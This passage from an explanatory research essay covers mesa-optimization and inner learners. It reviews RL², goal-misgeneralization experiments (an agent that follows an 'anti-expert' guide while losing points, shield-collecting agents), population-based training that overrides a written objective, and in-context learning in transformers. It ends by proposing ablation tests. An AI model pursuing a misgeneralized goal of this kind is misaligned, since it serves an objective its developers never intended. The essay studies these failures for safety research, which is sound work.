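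In a second version, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward turned negative for the choice that was still best. This made the agents' behaviour more random, and they adapted faster when the swap came. The inner reward opposed the outer one for those few episodes, but this raised the total outer reward over the agents' lifetime. So a conflict between inner and outer reward at a given moment is not enough to show that a learner is misaligned.

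Another world required agents to fetch a key, which earned no reward itself, before they could open a box. Agents trained on the real reward never learned to open a box, while those trained on the learned reward explored almost as well as possible. This supports the argument from sparse reward, but the program had a separate reward network built in, and only that network carried over from one lifetime to the next. A network without this imposed structure might have solved the problem differently. Zheng and colleagues also trained an RL² agent for comparison. It did better than the agents with the learned reward, which started each lifetime from a random policy and only later came close to its level.

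When the controls changed so that left became right and up became down, RL² and MAML did poorly because their policies were tied to the old controls. New agents could still learn from the learned reward, which depended on where they went and not on which action took them there. The reward also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves and for agents that used a different learning algorithm. Zheng and colleagues describe this as the difference between knowing what to do and knowing how to do it.

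A mistaken objective could carry over just as easily. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment and a biased model of reward. A better model of the environment would help the agent avoid blunders, but could also make it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

### Observing reward and pursuing it

Agents such as RL² receive each reward as an input, but nothing in the program makes them pursue it. During training, the outer loop also uses the reward to change the weights. Once the weights are fixed, the network's response to the reward depends on what was useful in the training tasks.

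It may have been useful only as a clue, like the payout of 0.2 that pointed Wang and colleagues' agent to arm 2. An agent can use such a code without any general tendency to seek higher numbers, just as it could use a code made of colours.

To find out how a trained agent uses its reward input, an experimenter can interfere with that input while the weights stay fixed. The possible changes include withholding the reward, reversing its sign, and giving it for something that never earned any in training. The likely results depend on the agent:

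| Change to the reward input | If the agent pursues the reward it receives | If it uses reward only to recognize familiar tasks | If it ignores reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | It stops improving | It stops improving | No change |
| Sign reversed | It turns to whatever now gives high numbers | It changes only if the new pattern resembles a training task | No change |
| Given for something new | It learns to do the new thing | It keeps to familiar behaviour | No change |

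Removing or changing an agent's reward signal can show that the agent uses the signal, but not for what purpose. Wang and colleagues' network performed at chance without its reward input. Wang and Kurth-Nelson changed another network's choices by raising or lowering the reward prediction error it received. An agent that pursues reward would be expected to produce both results, but so would one that treats reward as evidence about a familiar task.

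The walking-robot experiment is more informative because it rewarded something new. The ordinary meta-trained agent may have treated reward as information about how well it was walking, although the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that receives a cost as well as a reward after each action. Another input tells the agent its budget, which is how much cost it may still incur in the episode. With its weights fixed, the agent acted more aggressively when the researchers gave it a larger budget and more conservatively when they gave it a smaller one. Outer training had penalized the agent for episodes that went over budget, which probably encouraged it to respond to this input. The result is weaker evidence about how agents respond to reward itself, because the researchers did not reverse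 or withhold reward.

### The agent that followed its guide

One agent received its reward as an input but could do well in training without relying on it, because it usually had a guide. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), by DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team, describes a simulated three-dimensional world with coloured spheres that the agent has to visit in a hidden order. The agent gains 1 point for each correct sphere and loses 1 for each wrong one. During training, a second player that knows the order visits the spheres, but it disappears from time to time. The agent learns to follow this guide and to remember the route when the guide is gone. It does so with a recurrent memory and fixed weights. The team followed RL² and the similar network of Wang and colleagues in giving the agent its own reward as an input.

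Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replaced the guide with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it even as the penalties mounted, and scored far lower than a random policy, which would usually get 0 or 1. The agent's abilities were intact, since it still found its way around obstacles. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is an example of collapse.

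The agent received the rewards among its inputs throughout. DeepMind's shorter account of the work (2022) also notes that the agent followed the anti-expert even though it could observe that it was losing points.

The team had not rewarded the agent for following the guide, but they had used an additional loss to train its memory to encode the guide's position. Agents trained without this loss failed to solve even part of the task. The loss may have made following more likely than it would be in a simpler set-up, but nobody designed the agent to fail in this way. According to a reply in the online discussion *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, this case involved no coaxing, unlike several other examples that Shah and colleagues collected.

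Whether an agent of this type learns to act on its reward depends on its training tasks. In a simpler experiment, the Cultural General Intelligence Team trained one only in a small, flat world with four spheres. It first learned to follow the guide, then to remember the route, and finally to do without the guide by trying out orders. Because the program accepts the correct order in either direction, a random order has a one in three chance of being right with four spheres, compared with one in twelve with five. When the program made the worlds larger as the agent improved, the agent kept depending on the guide and never began to experiment. Agents in both experiments had access to their rewards, but only the one in the small world learned to use them to find the order.

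The team also found a memory unit in the guide-following agent that became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether it had gained or lost a point there. One would expect this if the agent tracked its visits regardless of reward. But the unit is only one of 512, and others may have responded to the penalties.

The agent may also have pursued reward but been too confident in guides. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that its guide is bad, and that following a good guide brings a penalty at 5% of spheres, while following a bad one brings a penalty at 90%. Each penalty then multiplies the odds of a bad guide by 18. After three penalties in a row, the odds are about 59 to 1, and the agent should start to explore. But if training has led it to treat a bad guide as impossible, no number of penalties will make it stop following the guide.

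So we can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether it had the wrong goal, or the right goal and a fixed belief about guides. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization broadly enough to cover both. They require that the agent could learn the intended task quickly and that its behaviour fits some other goal, but they don't assume that it represents a goal internally. Their experiment is therefore good evidence about the agent's behavioural objective and much weaker evidence about a mesa-objective. The same remedy may work in either case. The Cultural General Intelligence Team suggested training with a wider range of partners, so that following would sometimes be a mistake.

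### When the outer loop overrides a written objective

If people write the inner objective themselves, they might expect to know what the learner will pursue. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a small example where this expectation fails. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

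| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues wanted a short-sighted agent that would defect, so they set the discount factor to 0 to make the agent's learning algorithm optimize only the current reward. The algorithm on its own produced such an agent.

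They then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which runs several learners side by side. After a set number of steps, it ranks the learners by their most recent reward, replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, including their weights, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. A steady defector earns −0.5 per step and a steady cooperator earns 0, so if some learner happens to cooperate, the outer loop is likely to copy it. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, even though each learner's own algorithm kept pushing it towards defection.

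The outer loop had a similar effect on a network trained to predict two random numbers. Both had an average of 0, so the intended answer was 0 for both. But predicting above 0.5 for the first number fixed the second at 0 on the next step. If each number has a variance of 1, the intended answer has an average squared error of 2. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number and 0 for the second reduces the error to about 1.25. Networks trained by gradient descent alone gave the intended answer, but those trained with population-based training often learned to make the higher prediction.

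Krueger and colleagues call this *auto-induced distributional shift*, in which a learner changes the distribution of its own data. They also simulated a news recommender whose choices affected which users stayed and what interested them. With the outer loop, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately, but its user base and users' interests also changed faster. The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so the result is evidence about the outer loop, not about real readers.

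One explanation is that the outer loop considers a longer period than the inner one. Cooperation appeared with an outer loop that added up rewards over several steps, and disappeared when that loop counted only one step. But population-based training favoured cooperators even when it compared learners after every step. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier, so it tends to have the better reward when the learners are compared. A similar correlation led Q-learning, another standard algorithm, to cooperate without any outer loop. Even with a discount factor of 0, it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

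As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment. A cooperating learner then improved the next reward of whichever learner took its place, so the outer loop was less likely to favour it. This greatly reduced the problem in both small tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

Unlike the stone-collecting animal, which served the outer objective badly once its surroundings changed, these learners did better on the performance measure than before, but by a means their designers did not want. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of outer alignment. It is also the opposite of short-horizon bias, because the outer loop made the learners less short-sighted than intended. Either way, an engineer who looked only at the inner loop's loss would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

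### Many objectives for one behaviour

An outer loop that scores only behaviour cannot distinguish between inner objectives that agree on the training tasks, as in the mazes with red doors. A related problem arises in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where researchers try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the behaviour may not be enough to determine the reward function.

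Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, has no effect on which policy is best. Nor does adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over an episode of $T$ steps, nearly all the added terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

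If $\Phi$ is 0 once the episode is over, the extra term adds up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ over the episode, which no action can change. An agent that plans perfectly therefore has the same best policies with or without the extra term, in every environment.

Such a term can change what a limited agent does. Suppose $\Phi$ is 0.5 while the animal from the earlier example holds at least one stone and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Picking up a first stone now earns 0.5. Cracking a nut earns 1 but loses 0.5 by using up the stone, so it also earns 0.5 overall. Both are better than grass, so the animal again alternates between stones and nuts and reaches a fitness of 5. It behaves exactly as it did when every stone earned 0.5, so no amount of training among the nuts could favour one of these two reward functions over the other.

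Without nuts, the two rewards lead to different behaviour. If a second stone earns nothing extra, the animal picks up one stone, eats grass nine times and reaches a fitness of 0.9, compared with 0 when every stone earns 0.5. An engineer who had read both reward functions could predict this difference, but someone who had only watched the animal among the nuts could not.

For the guide-following agent, at least three objectives fit the training behaviour: staying near the guide, repeating the route it has shown, and visiting the spheres in the rewarded order. The agent's behaviour with the anti-expert is evidence against the third, unless the agent was simply too sure of its guides. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports a test that is evidence against the first. A guide showed the agent a wrong route and then disappeared, and the agent kept following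 that route alone, so it was evidently doing more than staying close to another player. Many objectives still fit both tests, and each new test can rule out only those that predict something other than what the agent does.

Short training episodes can create the same kind of ambiguity. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. Shields earn no points but protect the agent, and a collision destroys both the shield and the monster. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. It could do well either by always preferring shields to apples or by preferring them only while there were monsters. When it was then run in 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour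 fell between the two preferences. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

The 25-step agent's training data contained evidence against a liking for shields, because apples brought points and shields never did. But while both preferences scored well, the outer loop put little pressure on the agent to favor apples over shields. Shah and colleagues add that one can't predict from the scores alone which objective training will produce. That depends on the network's architecture, the training algorithm and chance, including the random starting weights.

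The same problem can arise in the inner loop after the outer loop has finished. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten sample dialogues about arithmetic. In each one, the computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then worked out the answer. Gopher performed well on expressions with one or three unknowns. But when the task was to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was before giving the answer, although the prompt told it to answer once it had the values of all the variables. The ten examples fitted always asking at least one question as well as they fitted asking only when necessary. So even a learner that takes its objective from its input can arrive at the wrong one if the input allows more than one.

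## Whether built learners are evidence about unplanned ones

Nobody chose the goal of the agent that kept following a bad guide, but its designers had deliberately given it a memory, a reward input and tasks in which remembering increased its reward. Worries about mesa-optimization mostly concern systems whose developers made no such choices. For example, a company training a network to predict text might want to know whether the network could contain a learner or an optimizer anyway. The systems in the earlier sections are evidence about this only to the extent that their results don't depend on how people set them up.

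In 2020, AI safety researchers debated an argument that these systems are strong evidence. It starts from the recurrent agents of Wang and colleagues and the later model of the prefrontal cortex:

1. The agent gets better at new tasks while its weights stay fixed.
2. It must therefore be running a learning algorithm in its memory.
3. A learning algorithm is a kind of optimizer.
4. The conditions that produced this one (a memory, reinforcement learning and a series of related tasks) are common.
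5. Capable systems will therefore tend to contain mesa-optimizers, whether or not anyone wants them to.

The argument became more persuasive because of reports that some of the researchers had not been trying to build a meta-learner when they noticed one. Nobody disputes that the agents improve while their weights stay fixed, but people disagree about what this implies.

### Why improvement may be no surprise

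One objection is that the agents' learning is unsurprising, because any good policy for a partially observable task reacts to its history. A network that plays Pong moves its paddle according to where the ball is, and a network that plays slot machines chooses according to which machine has paid out. People call the second reaction "learning" because textbooks describe learning algorithms for slot machines, but both networks are responding to their inputs. Anyone who works out the best policy for the slot machines will expect successful training to produce something similar.

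Suppose a successfully trained agent has a 95% chance of improving during a task if trained networks commonly contain search procedures, and a 94% chance if they don't. Seeing the agent improve then multiplies the odds that trained networks commonly contain search procedures by only about 1.01.

This is a good objection to treating the result as evidence of search, but training could have failed. Reinforcement learning often fails on tasks whose best policy is easy to describe, and only 14 of 50 networks reached the best possible performance on the task with two pictures. The experiments are therefore some evidence that training with a simple outer loop can find a good exploration strategy, though they are not evidence of search.

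Training can produce a second learner even though one is already running, partly because the outer loop usually changes the weights only after many episodes. A good third pull depends on the results of the first two, so the network has to use those results itself. Updating the weights after every pull would not necessarily help, because small gradient steps may be a poor way to record a payout, whereas training can give a recurrent network a useful way to update its hidden state.

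An inner learner can also be more specialized than the algorithm that trained it. OpenAI trained the network behind its robot hand Dactyl on many slightly different simulated hands, and the network adapts quickly to the hand it is controlling. It would be useless for learning a strategy game, but the much slower training algorithm could be used for either task.

### From learner to optimizer

The inference from learner to optimizer is weaker, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal which computation produced it. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues declined to say whether the systems of 2019 were mesa-optimizers. In the picture task, for example, a network might choose whichever picture had earned the most over the last ten steps and occasionally choose at random. This rule compares past rewards without searching through possible plans.

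Defenders of the argument can reply that crude rules score worse than the trained networks do. With the two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, a player who stays after a payout and switches after a blank has the same 75% chance of picking the better machine on every pull after the first. Over 100 pulls, this player averages 62.4 payouts, while the ideal tally averages about 74. A network that averages 74 must be using a better strategy. The comparisons with exact Bayesian solutions also suggest that meta-trained networks track sufficient statistics. *Meta-learned models of cognition*, which proposes meta-learning as a basis for models of human thought, likewise starts from the result that meta-learning can construct Bayes-optimal learning algorithms.

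This reply rules out the crude rule, but the tally is also a simple heuristic. The two-pull example showed that an agent can take the Bayes-optimal action without searching for it.

An agent that walks around a maze looking for the exit is searching the maze, whereas an optimizer in the 2019 sense searches through possible plans. Mazes may therefore be weaker evidence of such optimizers than they seem. A person who keeps one hand on the wall, for example, can find the way out of many mazes without comparing any routes. RL²'s second run through a maze was usually shorter than its first, so it must have remembered something, but remembering which turn to take at each junction might be enough to explain the improvement.

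Stored responses become less plausible as tasks become more varied. A table with an answer for every possible 40-bit input needs about a trillion entries. A network that finds each answer by a search of 64,000 steps can be far smaller, though a set of approximate rules could be smaller still.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "optimizer". The argument that a capable agent would contain one seems convincing only if the word changes meaning partway through. If it covers every system whose choices improve with experience, a learning algorithm is an optimizer by definition. But then the conclusion was clear before any experiment, since hardly anyone would call an agent capable if it couldn't learn quickly. In the stricter 2019 sense, the conclusion would be informative, but the experiments don't support the step from learner to optimizer.

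The distinction may matter less for safety than for the argument, because a large collection of well-tuned rules could act much like an optimizer in a wide range of situations. The guide-following agent was competent but steadily lost points, though nobody had found a search procedure inside it.

The brain might provide another reason to expect learned optimizers in highly capable AI systems. If the prefrontal cortex is an inner loop of the kind Wang and Kurth-Nelson propose, and people use it to search through plans, then the best-known example of general intelligence contains a learned optimizer. But both conditions are uncertain, and evolution may have built much of the necessary structure into the cortex before any learning from reward began. DeepMind's engineers similarly built look-ahead search into AlphaGo, their program for the board game Go, so its training didn't have to discover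 search.

### Four claims in the conclusion

The worrying version of the conclusion combines four claims: inner learners are possible, gradient descent can reach them, they arise without anyone seeking them, and their objectives diverge from the outer one. The probability that all four are true is

$$P(\text{possible})\,P(\text{reachable}\mid\text{possible})\,P(\text{unsought}\mid\text{reachable})\,P(\text{divergent}\mid\text{unsought})$$

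where each claim after the first is conditional on the ones before it. Built systems bring the first two factors close to 1 for learners, but are much weaker evidence about the other two.

Inner learners are clearly possible. Researchers can write down weights that make an attention layer take a gradient step, and they can build a network layer around a solver. Optimizers in the strict sense are also possible, because a person can program a search into a network.

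RL² and similar agents also show that gradient descent can find inner learners from random starting weights, though not always the best ones the network could run. The best evidence for inner optimization comes from the small transformers whose trained weights matched a gradient step on a regression loss. Such a step optimizes the fit to data. The recurrent agents provide no comparable evidence of a search over actions.

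An agent deliberately trained to learn is weak evidence about whether inner learners arise when nobody is trying to produce them. Better evidence has to come from comparing its training with ordinary training, and from systems whose training falls between the two.

Objectives can diverge, but the evidence doesn't establish how often they do, partly because researchers deliberately look for situations in which a learner will fail. When the sequence models of von Oswald and colleagues received regression examples, they kept fitting false pairs, so an inner loss that had suited their training was wrong for the new task. The guide-following agent's failure was more worrying, though either its goal or its beliefs could have caused it.

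The tests also froze the weights. If the outer loop keeps running, it can correct an inner learner whose habits have stopped earning reward, which may be one reason people's learned habits don't cause more trouble. The speed of the correction matters. Reward learning in an animal can respond within days, while evolution takes many generations. A language model with fixed weights gets no such correction until its developer trains it again.

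### What the designers supplied

Four features of RL²'s training may have carried the result. The network received the reward as an input, its memory lasted across several episodes, the program cleared that memory whenever the task changed, and the tasks came from a distribution in which learning paid off. Ordinary training has some of these features, though often in another form:

| Feature | RL² | Agent trained on one unchanging game | Language model trained on text |
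|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the input | Reward is a separate input | Sometimes visible, as with a score on the screen | The correct next word always follows |
| Memory across attempts | Lasts for the whole trial | Usually cleared after each game | Earlier text stays in the input |
| Resets when the task changes | Yes | Resets, but the task never changes | Roughly, where one document ends and another begins |
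| Varied tasks that reward learning | Chosen for this purpose | No | Varied, but usually not chosen for this purpose |

A separate reward input may matter less than it seems. Ortega and colleagues point out that an agent needs one only if its actions and observations don't already determine the reward. A language model gets complete feedback, because the word it was predicting is the next thing in its input.

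Memory across attempts is a larger difference for agents that play games. If the program clears the memory after every game, what the agent discovers in one game can help it in the next only through a change of weights. The agent can still learn within a long game, for example how a particular opponent plays.

Resetting the memory between tasks makes learning easier for the inner learner. In Ortega and colleagues' procedure for training a Bayes-optimal agent, each run begins with the memory in its starting state and a newly drawn task, so the network never has to detect that the task has changed or discard what it learned about the old one. A language model may have to do both when the subject changes mid-document.

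Ortega and colleagues also stress that meta-learning depends on skilful task design. A designer who wants a learner with a certain ability has to work out which property the tasks must have, and in 2019 the group knew of no adequate formal language for this. It could be much easier to get an inner learner of some kind than one with a particular ability, so this difficulty doesn't show that inner learners are unlikely to arise by accident.

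On these four features, RL² resembles a language model more than it resembles an agent that learns one unchanging game, even though that agent also uses reinforcement learning. Its success is therefore better evidence about inner learning in language models than in such agents. It is still weak evidence about what a language model's inner learner would pursue, because text prediction involves no reward to seek.

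### Learning when the weights could hold the answers

A meta-trained agent has to learn within each task because its weights can't contain the answer in advance. A network that learns from its input even though its weights could have stored the answers is better evidence about unplanned learners. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*.

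Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight characters with their labels, followed by one more character for the network to label. In the main set-up, each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could do well by memorizing the labels. In some sequences, called *bursty*, the final kind of character had also appeared several times earlier, so the network could also find the label in its input. To test for inner learning, they used new characters that were labeled only within the sequence, so memorized labels were no help.

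Transformers trained on evenly mixed sequences memorized labels but did not learn from their input. Inner learning appeared when enough of the sequences were bursty, and was stronger with more kinds of character and more variation among examples of the same kind. These conditions generally made memorization worse. The networks were good at both memorization and inner learning when a few kinds of character were very common and many were rare, roughly in the proportions found among words. The second most common word appears about half as often as the most common.

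Text has similar properties that nobody arranged. The name of a minor character in a novel may appear hundreds of times in that book and almost nowhere else. The study is therefore evidence that ordinary text favours inner learning, although Chan and colleagues built their sequences to test this. Finding the label of a similar written character is also a simple kind of learning that doesn't require an optimizer.

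Even if the data favour inner learning, whether it arises can also depend on the network's architecture. Recurrent networks of similar size trained on the same data did not learn from their input, although recurrent agents learn in memory when their tasks require it.

The experiments with Markov chains support the same conclusion, since a network could store all the training chains in its weights if there were few enough. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports that, soon after training began, networks predicted each state from how often it had occurred in the sequence so far, for almost any number of training chains. This is already a rudimentary inner learner, and it did not require especially varied tasks. Later, the networks either memorized the chains or switched abruptly to inferring the transitions. An inner learner can thus appear early and then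 disappear, or a better one can arrive suddenly, so an inspection at a single point in training could miss it.

Large language models are the most important intermediate case. Their outer loss rewards only prediction, yet they pick up patterns from examples in a prompt, and Demircan and colleagues found signals resembling temporal-difference errors in one of them. This is good evidence that inner learning can arise without meta-training. Some of this apparent learning may be recognition of familiar tasks, though, and the evidence doesn't show that the models have inner objectives about the world. Newer models are less clearly unplanned, because developers now know about in-context learning and some train for it directly, as Lin and colleagues did.

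### A single stream as many tasks

Ortega and colleagues call it *spontaneous meta-learning* when a single endless stream of data acts as many tasks, with a new task starting each time the network's memory returns to a particular state. If it returns at steps 2, 4, 7 and 10, for example, the data source's hidden states at steps 2, 4 and 7 serve as three hidden tasks.

The argument assumes that the network's capacity is limited. If the memory could identify the source's state perfectly, every return to the same memory state would also be a return to the same source state, and all the pieces would be the same task. With a smaller memory, one memory state can correspond to different source states, so the network has something to learn within each piece. The pieces also depend on how the network updates its memory, so the outer loop changes the tasks as it changes the network. The task distribution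 is therefore much less stable than one a designer would choose.

Whether inner learning helps depends on how fast the source changes. Suppose the stream consists of coin flips whose probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, with a 1% chance of switching before each flip. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693. One that uses only the last flip, and assigns a probability of 0.81 to the next flip matching it, reduces the loss to 0.48. A predictor given the current probability would reach 0.325, so using more past flips could reduce the loss further.

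If the chance of a switch is 50% on each flip, past flips don't help predict the next one, so memory is useless. If switches happen about once in a million flips, memory can still help, but the outer loop may have time to adjust the weights to each new value. Inner learning therefore has its clearest advantage when conditions last long enough for the network to learn them but change too fast for the outer loop to follow. For example, the topic of a conversation lasts for many words but changes from one conversation to the next. The rules of chess never change, so a network can learn them in its weights.

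### Removing the features one at a time

Researchers could test how much the designers' choices matter by starting with a set-up like RL²'s and removing the four features. The two slot machines with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 would do for a first experiment, with 100 pulls on each pair and a light in the agent's view that comes on after every payout. Each feature would have a full version and a reduced one:

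| Feature | Full version | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward input | The network receives the reward as a number | It sees only the light |
| Memory | Lasts for 100 pulls | The program clears it every ten pulls |
| Resets | The better machine changes only when the program clears the memory | It changes at random times, without warning |
| Task distribution | The left machine is better half the time | It is better 95% of the time |

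The reduced task distribution is meant to resemble ordinary training, where conditions vary somewhat but nobody has made learning essential. With the other features intact, an agent that always pulls left averages 72.5 payouts in 100 pulls, while an ideal learner averages about 74.8. Learning therefore adds about 2.3 payouts, compared with 24 in the full version. If networks still learn in memory for such a small gain, inner learners probably arise easily. If they always pull left instead, the full version's success depended a lot on its task distribution.

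Removing one feature at a time could miss cases where either of two features is enough, so researchers should train networks on all 16 combinations, with many runs of each. If 28% of runs succeed, as with the picture task, there is a 19% chance that five runs will all fail, but about a 0.1% chance that twenty will.

After training, the researchers would freeze the weights and test every network with the better machine on the left half the time, then repeat the test, clearing the memory after every pull. A network that learns in its memory should improve over the pulls in the normal test but not when its memory is cleared. As a further control, the researchers would train some networks without the reward input or the light. These networks should do no better than always choosing the same machine, since they have no evidence to learn from.

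The 2020 argument would gain support if inner learning survived in most combinations, including those with the uneven task distribution. If it disappeared whenever a particular feature was missing, researchers could check whether ordinary training has that feature. For example, if networks stopped learning without the reward input even though the light carried the same information, RL² would be weaker evidence about agents that only see a score on a screen. The result seems quite likely to be more complicated, with learning surviving the removal of any one feature but not several, given how much the data and architecture mattered in Chan and colleagues' experiments.

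None of these results would show that the networks search, because keeping a tally is enough for the slot machines. To test for search, researchers could repeat the experiment in changing mazes, close a door on a route the agent has already learned, and let the network run for a few extra steps before it has to move. The extra steps might help it choose a better detour if it compares routes internally, but should help much less if it relies on a stored response. Researchers would still have to look for the candidate routes in the network's activations and alter them to see whether its choice changed.

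Signs of search in networks trained with the reduced features would be much better evidence for unplanned mesa-optimizers than anything RL² has provided. Inner learning without search would support the view that the agents are simply good policies for partially observable tasks. Researchers should also vary network size. The number of training tasks at which small transformers switched from stored answers to a general method depended on their size, so a result from one small network might not hold for a larger one.
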